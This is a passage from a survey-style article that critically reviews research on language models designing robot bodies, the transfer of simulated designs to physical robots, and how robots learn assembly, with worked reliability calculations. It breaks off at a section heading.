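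Other researchers have run into the same repetitiveness. Qiu and colleagues stopped showing the model numerical scores because, when it saw them, it kept proposing near-copies of the highest-scoring designs. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), whose earlier program *LASeR* uses a language model to evolve soft robots, also treat a lack of variety as a main weakness of such searches.

Random sampling is an easy baseline to beat, though. Qiu and colleagues also compared RoboMorph's robots with RoboGrammar's on three terrains. The two were about equal on ridges, but RoboMorph did better on flat ground, with a four-legged robot on wheels, and on ice, with a wide six-legged one. Qiu and colleagues argue that RoboGrammar rarely finds wheels because it changes a design in small steps, whereas a language model can propose a whole new body plan at once. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they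 did not test an ordinary evolutionary search over the same grammar. RoboMorph also used about 200 GPU-hours per search, against 31 CPU-hours reported for RoboGrammar. Nearly all of the GPU time went on training controllers, since GPT-4o took only about four hours to write 1,600 designs.

Wang, Xu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they gave Auto-Robotist and a genetic algorithm the same number of bodies to test. On a 5 × 5 grid, Auto-Robotist had the higher average on all seven tasks. Its lead was substantial for carrying an object (8.19 against 6.40) and jumping (6.67 against 5.58), but negligible for walking (9.55 against 9.54). For pushing an object, the lead was smaller than the variation between Auto-Robotist's three runs. Ordinary mutation produced ten of every 25 new designs in Auto-Robotist, so the language model assisted a genetic algorithm more than it replaced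 one.

Auto-Robotist made larger gains when it reused its notes from the 5 × 5 search on a 10 × 10 grid. It scored 7.22 on carrying, compared with 1.38 for the genetic algorithm. This comparison is less fair, since Auto-Robotist benefited from an earlier search and the genetic algorithm started from scratch. The genetic algorithm's own 5 × 5 winner, simply enlarged, scored 3.41, so a better starting point would have closed part of the gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested a version with the notes but no example of an earlier body. It beat the genetic algorithm on three tasks and fell slightly behind on four. The rules in the notes seem to contain some useful knowledge, but on several tasks the model also needed a body to copy from.

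*Debate2Create* tests how much feedback helps. GPT-5.2 proposed 80 designs either all at once or over five rounds of criticism and revision, with the same amount of controller training. Working in rounds raised scores by 18% to 35%. This shows that the model uses simulation results, though an evolutionary search does that too. The main comparison method without a language model, Bayesian optimisation, could change only the robot's body, and on two tasks it produced robots that could hardly stand.

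Pairing each new body with the standard reward, and each new reward with the standard body, shows where the improvement came from. On Ant, the new reward alone raised the score by 17%, and the new body alone nearly tripled it. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the new body did 12% worse than the standard one under the standard reward, but 50% better with the reward written for it. A search that kept the reward fixed would therefore have rejected that body.

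A more capable model seems mainly to reduce the number of wasted training runs. In *Debate2Create*, three sizes of GPT-5 reached similar final scores on Ant, but 49% of the designs from the "mini" version barely moved, compared with 16% for the full model. The search discards failures, so a weaker model can catch up if it can try enough designs. However, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o led to better final robots than smaller models, so size may matter more when the model has to lay out a whole body instead of adjusting ten numbers.

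Wen and colleagues report scores 6% to 92% higher than those of *Debate2Create*, with GPT-5.6-sol and 30 new designs for each program. The higher scores come partly from better proposals and partly from reusing trained controllers, which *Debate2Create* does not do. Without that reuse, their program scored lower than *Debate2Create* on two of the five tasks. The videos also appeared to help, since removing them lowered the final score on all five robots, by 6% on Hopper and by half on a simulated swimmer, though each figure comes from a single search.

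None of these studies compares the language model with a range of strong general-purpose optimisers. This comparison matters because an elaborate method can look impressive next to weak baselines but be no better than a well-tuned standard one. In *PĀŅINI*, Debnath and Choudhury (2026) compared 30 search methods, none of which used a language model, giving each the same number of trials. Their own grammar-based method ranked first on average, but they could not distinguish it statistically from several standard optimisers. The robot bodies in that test had only five adjustable features, so knowledge about robots had little room to help.

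### Test robots the model may already know

The dimensions and reward functions of Ant, Hopper and the other standard robots have been on the web for years, as have papers about improving these robots. Blanking out the numbers in a file doesn't remove them from what the model learned in training. *Evolution Gym* (2022), the soft-robot benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues used, also appeared well before GPT-5.5. Qiu and Cygan accept that GPT-5.2 may have been trained on related files and design advice.

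The new designs do much better than the standard ones, so simple copying can't fully explain them. But the model may be reproducing published improvements, such as longer legs for Ant. If so, the designs are still useful to an engineer who wants a good Ant, but the results are a poor guide to how well a language model would design an unfamiliar machine. A stronger test would use robots and tasks created after the model's training ended.

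### Writing equations for a solver

Wilhelm and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking for engineering knowledge instead of a finished design. In their quadcopter problem, the catalogues list eight kinds of component and allow more than 77 billion combinations. GPT-5.5 receives the requirements and the properties listed in the catalogues, and writes equations that link them. Two of the equations in the final version give the power needed to hover and the resulting flight time:

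$$P_h = \frac{\big[(m_0+m_L)\,g\big]^{3/2}}{\eta_h\sqrt{2\rho A}}, \qquad t_f = \frac{\alpha E}{P_h + P_a} \;\ge\; 600\ \text{s}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass of the quadcopter, $m_L$ the payload, $g$ gravity, $\eta_h$ the hovering efficiency, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the area swept by the propellers. $E$ is the battery's listed energy, $\alpha$ the usable share of it, and $P_a$ a fixed allowance of 5 watts. A larger battery stores more energy but adds mass, and the power needed to hover rises faster than the mass. An engineer checks and corrects the equations. The solver then finds the combinations with the best trade-offs between cost, speed and payload.

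For comparison, Wilhelm and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose the parts directly from the same catalogues, 15 times for the quadcopter and 15 times for a small wheeled robot that follows a line. None of the 30 designs passed every check. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts whose listings lacked a property needed for the check. In the quadcopters, the usual fault was a mismatch between the power of the motors and the electronics that drive them.

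The equations that judged these designs came from the method under test, so failing them doesn't prove that a robot wouldn't work. An expert had separately written equations for the line-following robot, and 34 of the 69 best designs under those equations violated the language model's constraints. Only 7 of the 34 best designs under the language model's equations satisfied the expert's. The biggest difference was that the expert's equations counted all of the battery's listed energy as usable, while the language model's allowed for losses and a reserve. In the quadcopter equation, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 instead of 1 rules out any design that would fly for less than 12.5 minutes on a full battery, although the requirement is only 10 minutes.

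An engineer can see that assumption in an equation and measure the right value, which is harder when a language model only recommends a battery. The assumptions also strongly affect the result. Of the 43 best line-following designs under an early version of the equations, 19 broke the constraints of the final version. The method therefore reduces the work of building an engineering model but still needs someone who knows what to measure.

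### From a simulated body to CAD parts and circuit boards

Most of these programs output a simulator file that describes the robot as spheres and rounded cylinders. But a workshop needs a design that specifies wall thicknesses, bearing seats, screw holes and tolerances. It also helps if an engineer can change one dimension in CAD and have the rest of the part adjust.

Wen and colleagues went furthest towards this, in a demonstration separate from their benchmark tests. One generative model turned a picture of a four-legged robot into a three-dimensional surface, and another divided the surface into a body and limbs. Scripts then repaired and scaled the pieces, placed the joints and cut cavities to fit the chosen motors. The language model doesn't draw the parts but adjusts their dimensions. When it proposes a longer limb, the scripts move the joint and motor cavity and recalculate the mass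 and the simulated collision shape.

People did much of the remaining work. They designed the screw holes and fastenings by hand, which someone must recheck whenever the shape changes. They also left off the head and tail to make printing cheaper, and the printed torso differed from the simulated one. The robot walked indoors with 12 powered leg joints, but without the arm it was designed to carry. Wen and colleagues had not simulated the stresses in the parts, and thin connections tended to break. Their single video shows that a generated shape can become a working prototype, at least with help, but it does not measure how closely the robot matched its simulation.

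Circuit boards have received less attention in this work. Designing one means choosing components, deciding how to connect them, and fitting them and their copper tracks into the available space. Wilhelm and colleagues' quadcopter uses ready-made boards for flight control, motor control and power distribution. They use equations to check, for example, that a motor controller can supply the continuous power its motor needs. Wen and colleagues' robot runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small off-the-shelf computer. Ready-made boards are often good enough for a prototype, but a commercial actuator may need a custom driver board that fits inside the joint and gets rid of its heat. Neither group asked a language model to design such a board.

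## Do AI-designed robots work once they are built?

AI-designed robots usually work if the task is simple, though they tend to move more slowly than in simulation. The evidence is limited because most automated design projects never build a physical robot. Of the first five earlier projects listed in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), which date from 1994 to 2003, only one led to a physical robot. More recently, *Shape Your Body* (2026) optimises the bodies of walking robots, but its physical tests use three commercial robots with their original bodies, so they test the controller and not the new designs.

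### Printed crawlers and a silicone walker

The one early exception was Lipson and Pollack's *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). They evolved robots from bars, ball joints, artificial neurons and linear actuators, which lengthen and shorten a bar. Each search began with 200 empty designs and ran about 100,000 simulations. A program turned the chosen designs from points and lines into solid parts, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece, with the balls already inside their sockets. People entered what the printer could make into the simulator and snapped the motors into place.

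| Robot | Printing time | Distance in simulation | Distance when built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 22 hours | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 12 hours | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 18 hours | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The distances cover 12 cycles of the neural network. The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack scaled up the physical distances to match. All three robots moved in the way the simulation predicted, but the one with the shortest simulated distance went furthest. Lipson and Pollack attribute this to an unrealistic friction model, since the limbs of the other two robots slipped.

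In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues cut the search to ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Their program began with a simulated soft block, 20 by 14 centimetres, with holes and patches of muscle placed at random. It then used gradients to move and resize the holes and move the muscles. Legs formed between the holes, and the simulated robot reached half a body length per second.

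Building the robot took much more work. The team printed moulds, cast two silicone halves, sealed them together and connected an air supply to inflate the muscles. They coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and raked the floor between runs. The two halves were not quite symmetrical, so the team put the robot between rails to keep it straight. Over six runs it travelled significantly further than a robot with a random, unoptimised shape did over five. Scientific American's *Computers Sculpt Hopping Gelatinous Robots* gives its speed as half a body length per minute. If that is right, it was 60 times slower than in simulation.

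### From a text prompt to a walking robot

*Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) starts from a short description such as "frog". A commercial generative model turns it into a 3D shape within two minutes. A program then cuts the shape into a body and four legs with two joints each. It places the upper joints where the shape narrows and the knees where each leg is thickest, and cuts spaces for motors and electronics. An evolutionary search varies the limbs, body shape and joint directions, and reinforcement learning trains a controller for each version.

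People decided in advance that every robot would have four legs and eight motors. They also designed the snap-in motor cases and threw out generated shapes that were lopsided, disconnected or missing a leg. Printing took about a day per robot, and assembly by hand took minutes. Ringel and colleagues built four robots and tested them by replaying the joint positions of a simulated robot told to walk at 0.1 metres per second. They describe the resulting speed as sufficient. Replaying a recording is easier to set up than running the controller, but the robot can't correct a stumble.

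Ringel and colleagues say their method can produce a walking robot within a day, which is realistic for a short search. Their longer searches ran for 50 generations of 100 new robots each. At three minutes of training per robot, such a search takes 250 GPU-hours. Finishing it in a day would require more than ten GPUs, and printing the robot would take another day.

### Builds from 2025 and 2026

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes the most capable walking robots so far. The researchers first designed a module by hand. It has two 24-centimetre printed links joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board, and it can roll and jump by itself. Modules bolt together at 18 points, so five modules can form roughly 100 billion different bodies. The researchers searched among these bodies using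 Bayesian optimisation, training a new controller for each candidate over a million simulation steps.

The team built three of the designs, with three, four and five modules respectively. According to Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), the robots ran over gravel, grass, tree roots, sand and mud. Their controllers had trained only on flat simulated ground and received no further training. Yu and colleagues also timed the three robots on a flat floor and found that they ranked in the same order of speed as in simulation. However, a four-legged robot that the team designed by hand from the same modules also walked outdoors, so much of the successful transfer seems to be due to the module. The team also steered the search for the three-module design towards tall, symmetrical bodies.

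In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) designed robot hands that turn an object without cameras or touch sensors. One hand took about 21 hours: 6.5 to design, 12 to print, 48 minutes to assemble and 2 hours to get working. The team had already designed the modular parts, and they tuned the motor control on the finished hand. The best design had three fingers. In simulation, before final training, it turned objects at 1.85 radians per second, or one turn every 3.4 seconds. The physical hand took 5 to 15 seconds on the eight objects with reported successful times. It turned 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, while a hand with a human-like layout turned three. The simulation correctly predicted which of these two hands was better, but the better hand was slower in reality than in simulation.

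In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 design flexible robots that bend when motors pull on tendons. A design took less than nine minutes and cost $0.73 on average, and about 27% of the designs could do their task in simulation once trained. The team printed and assembled three of the best designs, all grippers. The grippers did the same tasks as in simulation, but the team compared the simulated and real motions only qualitatively. In all three tasks, the robot was attached to a large base with room for the motors. A crawling robot would have to carry its motors, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the crawling designs would work.

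Whether an AI-designed robot works once it is built seems to depend heavily on its task. In *A Design Co-Pilot for Task-Tailored Manipulators* (2025), a neural network proposed layouts for an arm made of ready-made modules. The researchers built the first layout they could assemble from the modules in their laboratory. It reached 36 positions among three obstacles without a collision, with an average accuracy of 0.6 millimetres. This result is impressive, but moving through free space depends mainly on geometry, which is easy to simulate. *Computational Design and Fabrication of Modular Robots with Untethered Control* (2025) describes three frog-like robots with skeletons and gaits optimised for different terrains. These robots have to push against the ground, and the researchers tuned their gaits by hand after building them.

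### Why bodies lose performance outside the simulator

If a controller performs badly on an existing robot, engineers can measure the robot, correct the simulator and retrain the controller overnight. But they can't measure a new body until it is built, and if it performs badly, they have to rebuild it.

Friction causes trouble because a foot grips only while its horizontal push $F$ satisfies $F \le \mu N$, where $N$ is the force pressing it down and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator uses 0.8 for $\mu$ and the real floor has 0.4, the foot slips at half the expected push. A robot that depends on hard pushes may barely move, while one that takes gentle steps may be unaffected.

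Simulated limbs and motors also perform better than real ones. A real printed limb, for example, bends under load and puts the foot in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found that some of their best simulated designs were impossible to build. The simulator let tendons pass through other body parts and let actuators have very large gear ratios without becoming bigger, heavier or hotter.

Manufacturing tolerances cause further errors. If a joint is half a degree off, the end of a half-metre limb is 4.4 millimetres out of place, and errors from several joints can add up. Fay and colleagues note that these discrepancies compound when a program optimises both the body and the controller in simulation.

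The search itself makes the gap larger, because it looks for high scores and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose the simulator gives a body $m$ the score $\hat J(m) = J(m) + \varepsilon(m)$, where $J(m)$ is its true performance and the error $\varepsilon(m)$ averages zero for every body. If $\hat m$ is the body with the highest simulated score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\hat m)\big] \;\ge\; \max_m J(m) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat m)\big].$$

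The winner's simulated score is therefore too high on average, even though the simulator has no overall bias. The larger the search, the larger this error. If all the bodies were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 would score about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 100,000 more than 4. Similar bodies have similar errors, so the effect of chance is smaller in practice, but a search can also find many similar bodies that all score too high because of the same fault in the simulator. The robots that Lipson and Pollack built fit this pattern, since the farther a robot travelled in simulation, the larger the share of that distance it failed to cover once built, though three robots are too few to prove the point.

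### How researchers narrow the gap

Randomly varying the simulated physics, which helps controllers transfer, can help with bodies too. The search then looks for

$$\max_{m,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(m,\pi;\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for properties such as friction and mass, drawn at random from a range $p$. A body that works only at one exact value of friction then scores badly. Yu and colleagues varied the mass, friction, link length and joint damping in every training episode. To imitate delays in the wireless link, they made the simulated robot carry out its previous command instead of the latest one half the time. They also capped the simulated torque at what the real motor can deliver at each speed. Randomisation protects only against errors that someone thought to include, though, and a body that copes with every kind of floor may be slower than one suited to the actual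 floor.

Another remedy is to let the search use only parts that people can make or buy. *House of Dextra* generates hands using rules that take joint limits from CAD models of real components. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* instead selects the finished designs that are easiest to manufacture. Strict rules narrow the search, however. The program in *House of Dextra* reshapes only the palm and otherwise combines predefined parts. People did most of the detailed engineering for the robots that transfer best from simulation to reality, including the modular walkers, so the success of these robots is weak evidence that a program could design a whole robot from scratch.

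Physical tests catch errors that nobody anticipated. *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (2026) took the three best tools from simulation, trained extra controllers for each, and tested each tool on a real robot over ten attempts to weigh out 15 milligrams of powder. These new measurements are a good defence against picking a tool for a lucky simulated score, and testing three designs takes little work when each is a small tool. *The science of soft robot design* proposes going further by building one robot, fitting the simulator to its measured behaviour, optimising the body and controller again, and building the result.

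A search can also work without a simulator. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) evolved the body and controller of a legged robot directly on the hardware. Different surfaces led to different bodies, and each body worked better on new surfaces that resembled the one it evolved on. This approach removes the sim-to-real gap but is slow. Matthews and colleagues say an earlier search on physical robots took hundreds of trials.

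### Does AI shorten the design of commercial robots?

Ringel and colleagues contrast their one-day process with the months that human designers typically spend on a robot. The comparison favors the program because those months include choosing motors, designing electronics and testing prototypes, while *Text2Robot* starts with the motors and electronics already chosen. A commercial robot also has to be cheap to mass-produce and last a long time.

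Figure's account of how it turned its second humanoid into Figure 03 gives an idea of what this involves. To cut the number of parts and the slow milling, its engineers redesigned nearly every component. Casting and the other processes that replaced much of the milling need expensive tooling, which pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{T}{c_{\text{milled}} - c_{\text{cast}}}$$

parts, where $T$ is the price of the tooling and the $c$ terms are the costs of making one part each way. For example, a $60,000 mould that saves $300 per part pays for itself after 200 parts. But a new shape may need a new mould, so frequent redesign, which is cheap with a 3D printer, becomes expensive. The part also needs a shape that fills evenly with metal and comes out of the mould. A search that scores only walking distance takes none of this into account, although engineers could add such rules.

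Figure also spent a year finding suppliers that could deliver components in the required volume and quality. It surveyed the existing touch sensors, concluded that they would not withstand real use, and developed its own. Checking that kind of durability takes physical testing, and faster design software does little to shorten it. Figure calls its sensor extremely durable but gives no failure rates in the announcement. It reports that the battery has passed UN38.3, a safety standard for transporting lithium batteries.

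Figure credits the redesign to its mechanical and electrical engineering teams and does not report any engineering hours saved by AI. It says each robot now costs "dramatically less to build" but gives no amount. This is a company's description of its own product, so it helps show what the work consists of but can't establish whether AI speeds it up. The laboratory times can't establish this either, because they measure only how long a program and a printer run after people have prepared the parts and rules. A direct test would give two similar teams the same brief, let only one use AI design tools, and count the hours until each had a robot that passed the same tests.

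## How do robots learn to assemble things?

To assemble something, a robot needs a plan for the order in which the parts go together, where to grip each one, and how to move its arms without hitting anything. It also has to correct small errors once parts touch, because an error of a fraction of a millimetre can stop one part from entering another.

According to *Fabrica* (Tian, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), engineers program most factory assembly robots by hand and build special equipment around them, and the robots then repeat fixed motions. Adapting this setup to a new product takes a long time, and the robots cope badly with parts that are slightly out of place.

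### Planning by taking the product apart

A product with $n$ parts has $n!$ possible assembly orders, which is 362,880 for nine parts and more than $10^{32}$ for thirty. Most fail because one part blocks another. A program that starts from loose parts may not reach the blocked step until near the end.

In assembly by disassembly, a program starts with the finished product in a simulator. It pushes each part in several directions to see whether it comes free, removes one that does, and repeats until no parts are left. Reversing the removals gives an assembly order and the path each part takes into place. If the program never has to backtrack, it needs at most $n(n+1)/2$ removal tests for $n$ parts, or 465 for thirty parts.

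The reversal works for rigid parts that slide together, but not for a snap-fit that goes in and won't come out, or for a cable, which has no fixed shape to move along a path.

Even an order that works geometrically can be a poor one. The half-built product may fall over, or someone may have to keep turning it. In *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (October 2026), von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge add these considerations to the search. Their program removes a part only if it has a clear path out, any tool it needs can reach it, and the rest stays stable with at most two parts held in place. It then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost,

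$$J = \sum_i \left( w_1 C_{\text{pose}} + w_2 C_{\text{top}} + w_3 C_{\text{dist}} + w_4 C_{\text{free}} + w_5 C_{\text{hold}} \right),$$

where the sum runs over the steps. The five terms penalise turning the product, inserting a part from any direction but above, jumping to a distant part of the product, squeezing a part through a restricted path, and holding parts that would otherwise fall. The program keeps the four cheapest partial sequences at each stage and drops the rest.

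On 136 products with 5 to 30 parts, this cut the estimated assembly time by 35% compared with a planner that removes the outermost part first. Most of the saving came from turning the product less often. The 35% figure is somewhat inflated because von Arx and colleagues tuned the weights $w$ on the same time estimate they used to judge the plans. With weights set by hand, the saving was 24%. Splitting the product into subassemblies saved no further time for one worker, though it let two workers build in parallel.

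The program writes its plans for people, although its time estimate comes from a simulated robot arm. The estimate covers the time to move parts, travel around the product and turn it. It includes no extra time for holding parts or for the precision a tight fit requires, which are two of the main difficulties for a robot.

A robot's plan also has to specify every grip and motion. Fabrica, a two-armed system that works from CAD models of the parts, plans these in stages. It uses disassembly to find which parts must go in before others, then tests a large set of possible grasps for each part and discards those that would cause a collision. One arm inserts each part while the other holds the structure steady, so a grasp that suits one step may force an awkward change of grip at the next. Fabrica therefore chooses the order and the grasps together. It favours sequences in which the held part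 supports the new one, the arms rarely change grip, and the gripper pads touch a large area.

Fabrica then designs a fixture, a tray with a cavity for each part. The tray holds each part at an angle that lets the arm pick it up from above and insert it without putting it down to change grip. Finally, the program plans the arm movements between steps. The whole process took three to ten minutes for each object that Tian and colleagues tested.

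### Why insertion needs correction

Suppose a robot has to put a 10-millimetre peg into a 10.1-millimetre hole. Even if the peg is perfectly upright, its centre must be within 0.05 millimetres of the centre of the hole. Errors come from the arm's joints and calibration, from the way the peg sits in the gripper, and from the position of the hole. If the combined error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each horizontal direction, the chance of landing within a distance $r$ of the centre is

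$$P = 1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ millimetres, the peg lines up on only about one attempt in 200.

On the other attempts it lands on the rim. A stiff arm keeps pushing towards its planned position, which can damage the parts or make the peg slip in the gripper. An impedance controller avoids this by making the arm behave like a spring. Leaving damping aside, it applies a force

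$$F = K(x_d - x),$$

where $x_d$ is the target position, $x$ is the actual position and $K$ is the stiffness. If an obstacle holds the part half a millimetre from its target, a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre gives a push of 50 newtons, while a stiffness of 1 gives half a newton. The soft arm can slide the peg across the surface without damage.

To insert a peg, a robot has to find the hole. A traditional method is to press lightly and move the peg in a small spiral until a force sensor registers a drop in resistance. Engineers have to tune this search for each kind of part. A learned controller can instead calculate corrections from position, force or image data, and the same controller may also work for parts with different shapes.

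### Three ways to learn the skill

Reinforcement learning in simulation became practical for assembly with Factory, a 2022 simulator that could quickly compute contact between detailed parts. In 2023, IndustReal transferred insertion skills from simulation to physical robots. In 2025, SRSA (skill retrieval and adaptation) started with a skill learned on an earlier task instead of training every new one from scratch.

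IndustReal also introduced a simple change in how the robot carries out a policy's corrections, which Fabrica still uses. Normally each correction $a_t$ is added to the part's actual position, so the next target is $x_t + a_t$. The spring force is then never much more than $K a_t$, and friction may hold the part still however often the policy repeats the correction. IndustReal adds the correction to the previous target instead:

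$$x_{d,t+1} = x_{d,t} + a_t.$$

While the part is stuck, the target keeps moving ahead of it and the robot pushes harder. This helps when the real friction differs from the simulated friction, but the robot needs a limit on the force in case the part is stuck because it is in the wrong place.

A controller can also be trained on the physical robot. The robot attempts the insertion, and a person takes over by remote control when it goes wrong. The controller learns from both the robot's attempts and the person's corrections, and the person intervenes less as it improves. Tian and colleagues cite SERL, a 2024 software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots, as an example of work that achieved high-precision insertion.

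This approach has no sim-to-real gap, but practice is slow. At ten seconds per attempt, one robot makes 360 attempts an hour, while a thousand simulated robots working at the same speed make 360,000. Someone also has to supervise, and the parts wear out. Training this way is easier to justify when a factory will repeat the operation many thousands of times.

Because vision-language-action models learn from recordings, engineers don't have to write a reward function or model the contact. A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, which is a weakness for assembly. In 2025, Tian and colleagues described learning from demonstrations as useful for long tasks but lacking robustness and generality.

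These models have since improved at tasks that involve contact. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable of this type. According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), it had a higher success rate than the previous model at closing the lid of a toolbox (93%, up from 0%), taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table (75%, up from 29%), and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (52%, up from 0%). However, none of the three tasks requires a tight fit.

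The model's factory trial did not involve assembly either. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the time the task took or the pace of the line.

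*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, as saying that a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly and that little of the gain was lost on the real line. If so, adapting a general model to a new handling task may now take weeks. The trial provides less evidence about insertion, because the robot only has to put a bracket in the right container.

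A factory could combine these methods. A vision-language-action model might find a part and bring it to the right place, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning might handle the last few millimetres.

### Fabrica: building whole objects

Much of the earlier work that Tian and colleagues review covers a single insertion from above with a fixed grasp. They tested Fabrica on seven complete objects: a beam and a plumber block (five parts each), a car and a gamepad (six each), a cooling manifold (seven), a duct (eight) and a stool (nine). Some parts go in from the side.

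A planned path takes each part close to its destination, and then a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over. To make the learning easier, Tian and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that every straight insertion looks like a downward one. The policy receives the estimated position of the part in these coordinates and outputs a small correction to the planned motion, so the action is

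$$a_t = a_t^{\text{plan}} + \pi(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the estimated position. The reward is simply the negative of the distance to the goal. Such a plain reward is enough because the plan has already brought the part near its destination. Training in simulation includes 3 millimetres of random error in the part's position, and the finished policy runs on the physical arms without further training. It uses no camera images.

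In simulation, robots that followed the plan without correction succeeded on at most 24% of insertions, and on none for the stool. Policies trained on all the parts of one object succeeded on 70% to 99% of insertions, and a single policy for all seven objects succeeded on 59% to 99%.

Tian and colleagues then built each object three times with physical arms, allowing up to three tries per insertion.

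| Version tested | Successful insertions on physical robots |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the same object | 80% |
| Policy trained only on the other six objects | 80% |
| Without optimising the order of parts | 71% |
| Without optimising the grasps | 64% |
| Without rotating the coordinates | 61% |
| An earlier planner, adapted to two arms and given a learned policy | 55% |
| Planned path with no correction | 23% |

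The second row is the most encouraging, because the policy had never trained on the object it was assembling. The numbers are small, though, with only 12 insertions in three builds of a five-part object and 117 in three builds of all seven objects. The middle rows show that planning and contact affect each other. A poor grasp lets a part slip during insertion, and a poor assembly order leaves the part unsupported.

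Fabrica almost never finished an object without help. It finished 81% of the time when a person could step in once during a build, and 95% of the time when a person could step in twice. Small parts slipped between the gripper pads, and errors built up over the larger assemblies until the last parts no longer lined up. Sometimes the gripper holding the structure was in the way, because the training simulation did not include it. Real errors were often much larger than the 3 millimetres used in training.

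The tests also left out much of ordinary assembly. Every part was light and sat in its own cavity. The robot never had to turn the half-built object over, tighten a screw or connect a cable.

### Screws and cables

To drive a screw, a robot has to insert it straight into the thread, turn it without jamming and stop at the right torque. The planning that comes before this is only partly automated. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5.4 decide from images whether each of 158 furniture parts needed a screwdriver, a hex key or no tool. It was right for 88.6% of them, compared with 64.6% for always answering "no tool". In a separate test with ten screwing tools, it correctly identified both the tool's axis and the end that touches the screw for only five. A robot following a plan with that mistake would hold the tool the wrong way, though a person reading the plan could easily correct it.

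Cables are harder to plan for because the simulators these planners use treat parts as rigid. Von Arx and colleagues tested their sequences on products that can be taken apart without bending any parts. Vision-language-action models don't need such a simulator. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini Robotics 2.5 included tying a bow on a gift box, which requires good control of a flexible material. Plugging in a cable also requires a tight insertion, and a loose plug may look the same as a secure one.

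### The arithmetic of reliability

Small error rates matter because a robot takes many steps to assemble. If each of $N$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole build succeeds with probability $p^N$. For 200 steps,

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13, \qquad 0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore finishes about one build in eight without a fault. At 99.9% it finishes about four in five, which happens to be close to the first-pass yield that Figure reports for whole robots. The 96% from the Mercedes-Benz trial would be far too low for this many steps. If that figure applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a container would be right only 66% of the time.

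Retrying changes the result dramatically, provided that the robot notices its mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of failures that the robot can both detect and undo, and suppose it gets one more try at each. The chance that a step still fails is then

$$f = (1-p)(1-qp).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $q = 1$, one step in 10,000 fails and 98% of 200-step builds succeed. With $q = 0.9$, 80% of builds succeed, and with $q = 0.5$, 36% do. Catching nine failures in ten and retrying once therefore helps about as much as cutting each step's error rate tenfold. It is often easier, too, because the robot only has to recognise a bad result, not prevent it.

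The formula is valid only if the second try is as likely to work as the first, and Fabrica's results cast doubt on that. If its 80% success rate applied equally to every insertion, the system would complete a five-part object 41% of the time and the nine-part stool 17% of the time. The actual rate was close to zero for most objects because, according to Tian and colleagues, certain difficult steps failed consistently, even with three tries each. If the grasp is bad or an earlier part has moved, repeating the same motion doesn't help, and the robot has to do something different, such as letting go of the part and gripping it again.

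Detecting errors is useful even when a person has to fix them. *Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that builds LEGO structures. A camera inside each fingertip checks whether the arm has picked up or released a brick. Two other cameras compare the structure with a simulated image of how it should look. When something is wrong, the robot pauses until a person fixes it, then carries on.

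The robot finished all four test designs, of 14 to 36 bricks, on the first attempt. An earlier two-armed system without these checks had to start again after each failure. It needed five attempts to finish the smallest design and never finished a 29-brick design, placing fewer than eight bricks on average before failing. The comparison counts a build with human repairs as a success, so it measures how well the robot avoids starting over rather than how well it works alone.

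Starting over is expensive. The expected number of steps needed to get $N$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^N}{(1-p)\,p^N},$$

which comes to about 646 for 200 steps at 99%. A robot that could repeat only the failed step would need about 202. If people had to fix every failure, a factory making 100 robots a day in this way would need 200 repairs a day at 99% reliability and 20 at 99.9%.

The most troublesome faults go undetected during assembly. A half-seated connector may pass a position check and come loose weeks later. Fixing it after the robot is finished can mean taking apart everything built on top of it.

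### Designing the product for the robot

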